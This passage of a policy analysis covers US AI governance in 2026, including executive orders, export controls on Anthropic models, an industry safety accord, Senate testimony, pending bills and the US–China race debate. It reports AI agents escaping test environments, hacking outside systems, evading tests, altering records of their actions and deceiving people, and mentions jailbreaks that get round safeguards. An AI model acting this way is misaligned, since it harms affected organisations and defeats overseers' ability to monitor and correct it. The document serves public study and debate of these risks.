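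The order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". Many people misunderstood this time limit. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), for example, describes the 30 days as coming before companies release a model more widely. A company following the process would show a model to the government first, then to selected companies, and perhaps later to everyone. The order sets no minimum wait before either of the later steps.

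Biden's 2023 order was broader, and its reporting rules were compulsory:

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Hacking |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
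| Legal basis for the duty | Defense Production Act | None, because there is no duty |
| Main agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the text rules out a licensing requirement |
| Civil rights, workers, privacy | Separate sections on each | Not covered |

One technical advantage of the Trump order is that the NSA tests what a model can do, at least in hacking. Altman had told senators he preferred that approach to a limit on computing power. But the threshold is secret, so the public cannot check it, and officials who help choose the trusted partners can favor some companies over others.

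Trump also gave the work mainly to security agencies and the Treasury. His order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and it gives the agency that houses CAISI only an advisory role.

Biden's 2023 order was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*). The title of Trump's order includes "Innovation" and "Security" but not "safe" or "safety". The testing bodies in Washington and London had already dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

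### Export controls on an American model

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released as successors to the preview. On June 11 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Bessent that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards with cleverly worded requests.

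The next day, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer.

An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the models anyway. Officials also said the company had failed to "honor" the new executive order. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable, and a person close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. A few weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic had withdrawn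 that access.

Sacks had reportedly warned in May that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The complaint that Anthropic had not honored a voluntary order suggests his concern was reasonable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the June restrictions as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

Frazier and Rozenshtein had also predicted something like this, but drew the opposite lesson. Two weeks before the shutdown, they argued that without a settled process, the White House would quickly improvise a response to the next scare. The order was nine days old when Jassy called, and agencies had about seven more weeks to develop its threshold and tests. With a working system, officials would have had an option between doing nothing and forcing two products offline, and Anthropic would have known what the government expected.

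The form of the restriction also shows whom officials feared. A jailbroken model is dangerous in anyone's hands, but Commerce barred only foreigners.

### From hackers to models acting on their own

Until July, officials mostly worried about people using AI to break into computers. That month, hundreds of AI agents worked together in an incident that involved OpenAI's systems and affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raw Story reports that the incident made officials more worried about models operating outside human control. By then, Wiles, Bessent and others were meeting almost daily. Vance joined White House staff in studying threats to power grids and water systems, and health officials joined discussions of biological weapons.

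Staff at the AI companies went further on July 28, when more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They said competition prevented any one lab from slowing down alone. The next day, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trump rejected a coordinated slowdown and continued to talk about staying ahead of China.

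In August, the White House and the companies were working on confidential safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Officials also finished the testing framework the June order had called for. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

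Congress played little part in these decisions. Lawmakers held a closed discussion in April, a House China committee hearing on April 16, and a cybersecurity hearing in June, but Congress passed no law on testing frontier models.

### What changed officials' minds

The demonstration of Mythos's hacking ability best explains the change in policy. Officials had heard forecasts of very powerful AI for years, and the president's advisers had publicly rejected the most urgent ones. They began planning reviews within weeks of learning what Mythos could do, and the order they wrote deals almost entirely with hacking.

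Public anger about AI was a weaker influence. Data centers had become unpopular, including among Trump's voters. Days before the canceled signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing compulsory. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) notes that much of Trump's movement favored regulation. This pressure may have helped Wiles, a political strategist, eventually persuade Trump. But the order doesn't mention electricity bills or jobs, and it probably would have dealt with one of them if anger over data centers had been the main cause.

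Heise online's *Rethinking at the White House*, citing the New York Times, attributes the change of policy to officials' concern about the political consequences of a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI. That concern also depended on Mythos's hacking ability.

Forecasts probably contributed to the policy change indirectly. Anthropic's leaders had long expected models to develop dangerous abilities, which gave the company a reason to test for them and to hold Mythos back. The government already had a center for testing models partly because people with similar expectations had argued for one.

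Still, officials adopted only a small part of what those people believed. On June 10 Amodei called for mandatory outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Trump's order covered only hacking, and it made the tests voluntary.

In these reports, Vance talked about banks, hospitals and water plants, Bessent about the financial system, and Hassett about software vulnerabilities. None of the officials quoted said that AGI was near. The fears that followed the Hugging Face incident were closer to San Francisco's worries about loss of control, but they too were a response to something that had already happened.

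## September–December 2026: Insiders' warnings, Senate testimony and the "Super Intelligence" order

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Lawmakers now had real examples of AI systems acting outside their instructions, but they still had to decide whom to believe about how much worse such behavior could get, and how soon.

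### Coxon's post

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity in the company. Some former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks thought it could happen "in the next few years".

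Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, Coxon's warning gave a date, only about four years away. He gave no probability, and an employee who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both say that AI "could" kill everyone. The post and the replies are good evidence that some people at Anthropic hold this belief, but a handful of volunteers on X can't show how common it is. Anthropic's August survey of its staff had measured how capable they expected AI to become, not whether they thought it could kill everyone.

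Coxon's sacrifice makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. The date in his warning also changed slightly by the time it reached Washington. Axios's summary said that AI could end humanity "in the next decade", a period that runs to 2036.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" so that a person could turn an AI system off. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about a red line for China at the 2025 hearing, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

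Not every Democrat believed Coxon. "I think he's wrong," said the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who spoke anonymously. The lawmaker said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Safety advocates had started talking about security instead of extinction partly to avoid this reaction. The lawmaker still liked the idea of a select committee, because then the lawmaker's staff wouldn't have to learn much about AI.

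Some Republicans, including Vance, had long suspected that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, and Anthropic was especially unlikely to persuade them otherwise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A suspicious reader could take the warning as advertising, although companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks.

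Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a data center bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of them had reached the House floor by September 17. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

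On September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, with independent evaluators checking the models and states free to go further. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They gave no date for AGI, so someone who thought it was decades away could have signed.

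### The word "superintelligence"

President Trump said at the United Nations on September 22 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." He then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

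A week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change the wording of statutes or require agencies to rewrite old regulations and contracts.

Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows its definition from an existing federal law on AI. That law covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes an email spam filter, so a federal agency's use of "SI" doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

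Trump adopted the San Francisco term without the forecast attached to it. His stated reason for changing the name had nothing to do with machines that outperform people. His line about winning sounds like Aschenbrenner's argument that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage, but Trump first said "whoever wins AI" and then substituted the new word.

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the same word for something they wanted to prohibit. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offer a third meaning:

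| Use of the term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Usual technical sense | AI better than the best humans at virtually everything |
| Trump's order | Everything that federal law already defines as AI |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; also AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |

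The word "matches" sets the bill's threshold at about the level of AGI, well below superintelligence in the technical sense. A court might even decide that some models on sale in late 2026 already match people across a "broad range" of tasks. Roll Call described the ban as covering AI that "exceeds human cognition", which would have made the bill seem narrower to its readers than it was.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until November 28, 60 days after the signing, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. A definition based on ability would bring the federal term closer to the technical one, but most of the software that agencies use would no longer qualify.

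### The accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The accord's text is one page long, and the signatures are on a separate page.

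Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
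3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Large companies already check their accounts in a similar way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But US law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, a federal board inspects the audit firms, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false reports. The accord has no comparable legal requirement, inspections or criminal penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would break no law.

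The accord goes further than the June order on hacking, because it also covers models that misbehave on their own. It does not deal with automated AI research or limit how fast companies may improve their models. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The argument over regulation continued after the signing. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". During Altman's speech that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord requires internal teams of this kind, but they can help only if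 executives listen to them.

Amodei had meanwhile adopted the language of the race. "If we do this right, we can win safely," he said at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Since 2023 he had argued that a lead over China would allow more time for safety, and the phrase shortens that argument by leaving out the extra time.

On October 4, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new group that included Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By early December, the group had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The accord had not set a deadline. The companies will still choose and pay their auditors.

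### Kokotajlo's testimony

The day after the signing, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and they were starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He thought they could succeed "any year now" and put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

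He described his date as a personal guess and spent most of his five minutes on what would happen afterward. About a thousand AI agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. A company that automated its research would run groups hundreds of times larger:

1,000 agents × several hundred = several hundred thousand agents

People now manage AI systems roughly as they would employees. Kokotajlo expected them to become more like directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who had admitted that he "barely" looked at raw code anymore.

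Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect misbehavior to become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test will be weaker evidence of how they act elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he said this was becoming less reliable. Models are also getting better at hacking, and some have already tried to alter records of their actions.

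The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. According to Kokotajlo, the agents knew they were acting outside their assigned tasks, and they had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests, which failed to predict the behavior. But people did discover the attack, so those models could not yet hide their misbehavior, or at least did not manage to. Kokotajlo's fear was about what would happen "a year or two" later, which no past incident can confirm.

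If he is right about testing, the accord has a serious weakness. Its outside auditors must judge whether a company's controls work, and they will probably rely partly on tests that the models may detect.

### His two requests

Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. He said several rogue groups of agents had emerged, and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to him, METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident and had spent six days on the premises. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death and "blocked from asking questions" about the other dinosaur escapes.

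He also wanted the government to make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half, and suggested 10% as an example. The rest could go to customers and safety research.

A cut from 50% to 10% would leave the researchers with a fifth as much computing power. But the labs keep adding chips. If their total capacity grows about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2026, research computing would return to its old level in:

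log 5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.16 years, or about 14 months

After that it would grow as fast as before. The delay to automated research would probably be shorter, because researchers with fewer chips would drop their least useful experiments first. The proposal would provide a delay of about a year, unless the government kept lowering the limit.

The rule would also be hard to police, because a company could label an experiment "safety research" even if it made the model more capable. And a limit that covered only Anthropic and OpenAI would give Google and xAI a chance to overtake them. Kokotajlo said that if a slowdown was real, progress toward automated research at the two companies should visibly slow. Checking this would help answer the suspicion that the labs want regulation to protect their own position, but the labs hold the data, so the check would work only if his request for transparency were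 met.

Neither request required China's cooperation. "AI 2040: Plan A", by contrast, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China. Since 2023, most discussions of a pause in Washington had ended with the objection that China would carry on, which such a deal would answer. A deal had also become less politically remote. President Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit in the week of September 21, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders wanted the two presidents to discuss a ban on superintelligence.

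Time is the main difficulty. The first American and Soviet agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons took two and a half years to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972. When Kokotajlo testified, the end of 2028 was two years and three months away. The nuclear agreements also relied on satellites that could count missile silos. Satellite images can show a data center, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Faster AI progress increases both countries' need for a deal but leaves them less time to work out how to verify one. Kokotajlo's requests were weaker, but Congress could act on them without another country's agreement.

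### The forecast gets shorter

Six weeks after the testimony, on November 10, the AI Futures Project published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which is close to what Kokotajlo told the Senate.

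The authors also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had been about mid-2029.

Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. This is more direct evidence than the trend in the length of software tasks, because it concerns the process they were forecasting. But it covers a single company, and a speed-up so far does not show that AI can take over the parts of research that people still do. In 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier twice, so an official would be unwise to treat the latest date as settled.

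The change still matters for policy, because a senator who accepted the testimony in September might reasonably have planned for a law passed in 2027 that took effect in 2028. Under the November forecast, automated AI research would probably arrive before that law took effect.

### The bills

By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three bills on frontier AI that Hashim and colleagues considered serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A year earlier, Trump had signed an order against such laws. None of the three bills had become law, nor had the Sanders–Casar bill.

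| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Sanders (independent), Rep. Casar (Democrat) |
| Who checks models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | A new cabinet department |
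| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards | Developers need approval | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval; superintelligence banned |
| Limit on pace | Regulator can cap growth in abilities or in resources | No direct limit | No direct limit | Pause until the department has rules in place |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft that followed, CAISI, the government's testing center, could require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set limits and maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took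 unintended actions that harmed outsiders, as in the summer's hacking incidents.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department had left loss of control off the center's list of duties. Eighteen months later, members of both parties wanted the same center to limit how fast AI could improve, though only one Republican was a sponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally backed Trahan's revised version.

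Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further. It would stop advanced AI development until the new department had written its rules. People who broke its bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but it would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans. Models have already deceived people in tests, so this could rule out systems that companies sell today. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

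In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the company that had warned most loudly, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. In June, though, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases. The discussion draft was an opening offer and may have reflected what Anthropic thought Republicans would pass, as its 2025 submission to the White House probably did. But the company was also preparing to go public, and Hashim suspected that it had put its business interests first.

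### Models that stay inside the labs

On November 24, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

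A law that depends on release might not cover a model that a company keeps to itself. Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, requires approval before a developer releases a model. Yet automated AI research would happen inside the company, where the breakouts from test environments also happened. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

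The bill's weakness is its schedule. The commerce secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. If Trump signed the bill on January 1, 2027, they would start in July 2028, about six months before the even-odds date Kokotajlo gave in September and at least six months after the date his group described in November as likely.

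Trump had pushed back against new safety rules, so he might well veto such a bill. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and several said in September that AI should be one of their first subjects. House Democrats were considering a select committee, and most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has argued instead for a joint committee of the House and Senate.

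A joint committee would let the two chambers learn from the same witnesses and staff, but most such committees cannot send bills to the floor. Congress made an exception in 1946 for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which wrote nuclear legislation for three decades. A committee without that power would have to persuade existing committees to take up its proposals, and some of their members already dislike sharing jurisdiction.

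## Was China racing toward AGI?

People who say that America is racing China to AGI usually make four claims: China's leaders want AGI, Chinese companies want it, a Chinese developer could get there first, and getting there first would be decisive. Only the claim about companies has strong public evidence. The other three need more careful treatment because Washington has used the race to justify power plants, chip controls and looser rules, and in 2024 a congressional commission used it to call for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

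### What Chinese leaders say they want

In 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, announced a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. But a country can lead in AI without building AGI, and the government's later plans are mostly about using AI. Its main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through many industries, partly to help the economy cope with demographic change. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made countries rich through wide use.

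Other official texts mention AGI, but vaguely. The summary of an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing its risks. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a versatile chatbot, while an American who reads it translated as "AGI" thinks of a machine that matches people at everything.

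The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. By that test the US government isn't racing either, since private companies own the chips and Congress never funded the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also argues that a US government determined to win would hardly have let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

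Some Chinese experts and officials have taken the dangers of very advanced AI seriously. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. Under a Chinese security standard, companies should be careful with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements about risk, so their collection can't show how common such views are, but it does show that the ideas were circulating among people who advise the government.

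### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies openly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. The head of Zhipu AI has stated the same goal.

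Transformer doubts that Chinese companies are investing enough to be serious about AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is poor evidence of a company's ambition when it cannot buy what it wants. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, roughly $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

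Researchers in China disagree more about how to reach AGI than those in San Francisco, where the usual answer is to train language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks a system must first be able to act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Researchers who hold this view may want AGI badly without seeing a reason to build the world's largest data center.

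### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has made the best-known case that the race is largely an American invention. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, written with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China in 2025, makes several points:

- Most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and doubt that current methods will be enough.
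- China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and they may not even want it.
- China is writing rules for AI and has shown interest in working with other countries on its risks.
- The companies that really are racing are American, and they cite China when they want more electricity or fewer rules.

In a later book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

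In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete with it. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Altman's warning came years before any Chinese company had a model close to the American ones.

The writers who say that China is not racing depend heavily on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. These writers also rely mainly on public documents, and a secret program would not appear in a five-year plan.

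The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that most of his facts are right but China could still join the race later. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected China's leaders to take AGI seriously once they saw what it could do. If he is right, an industrial plan from 2025 is weak evidence of what Beijing will do in 2027. China has the engineers and electricity to start late, and it might steal the models. Ó hÉigeartaigh also grants, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might plausibly reach a stage where the leader can keep its lead indefinitely.

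This reply is a good argument for protecting American models and watching China closely. It is a weaker argument for hurrying, because the United States would be speeding up to beat a program that may not exist. The United States did this with the atomic bomb. American scientists began work on it because they feared a German bomb, and they continued after learning that Germany was nowhere near building one. Some of them later regretted it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns against repeating the mistake and cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. It suggests checking China's progress directly, for example by using power grid data to estimate how much electricity Chinese data centers consume, and by tracking smuggled chips.

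### Could a Chinese company get there first?

China is far behind in computing power. In November 2026, in "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7% as much computing capacity, so Colossus 2 was about 14 times as large:

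1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14

China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. If large sites grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the leading labs' total capacity in 2026, a site of Horinger's size would take almost two years to match today's Colossus 2:

log 14 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.9 years

This is only a rough guide, because it compares two sites rather than two countries.

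Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than the hardware would suggest. In late 2026 the best of them trailed the best public American models by months, though American labs had stronger models they had not released. Chinese developers have published clever ways to train models cheaply. They have also learned from American models and rented American chips abroad.

The first kind of help is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice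 in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is much more useful for following the leader than for overtaking it. If it is the main reason for China's progress, Chinese labs will probably stay some months behind for as long as they depend on it, and they will have less to copy if American labs don't release their best models. If most of their progress comes from their own research, a Chinese lab could eventually take the lead, provided it had enough chips.

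In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the second kind of help. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could use them over the internet in data centers in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips going into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expected that losing such access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, unnamed sources told The Business Times. The Trump administration had begun withdrawing Biden's worldwide chip rule eighteen months earlier, but now it too was regulating data centers abroad, though for a narrower purpose.

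Huawei's chips may eventually make such rules less effective. In December, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That is progress, but answering users' questions demands less of a chip than training a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing.

A Chinese company is therefore unlikely to reach AGI first by building more than the Americans. It could do so through its own discovery, through theft, or by continuing after American companies stopped. Theft is a real possibility. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level scale for lab security, on which only the top level would stop a determined state, and puts the leading companies at level two or three.

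### Would first place be decisive?

People such as Aschenbrenner expect automated AI research to turn a small lead into military dominance. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumes the side in the lead can control its own AI systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing, by which they mean acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, is against a country's own interests. In their account, supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that the first country to control it could dominate the others, that national security depends on which country that is, and that some rival is racing or will. If all four are true, countries seem to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

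Their first objection is that racing creates several dangers, and learning to control AGI would remove only one of them. A government or a small group could use an AGI it controlled to seize power. A rival could start a war to avoid being dominated. Rapid change could break institutions one after another, and people could gradually hand over decisions to AI because their competitors had. Laws and treaties might reduce these dangers, but a race leaves less time to put them in place.

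Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, but a warning does little good if the company feels unable to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

They then question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. A country might need to be many generations ahead, rather than one or two, to dominate a nuclear power. Rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data center. A sudden acceleration might give one country a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

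They illustrate the argument with scores, in which a higher number is better for the country making the choice:

| What the two countries do | Scores if racing looks attractive | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the last set of scores, racing and restraint now do equally well against a rival who holds back, but racing still does better against a rival who races, by 1 to 0. The scores alone do not favor restraint, so the argument also depends on the claim that a country's own choice changes what its rival does.

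### Would restraint let China lead?

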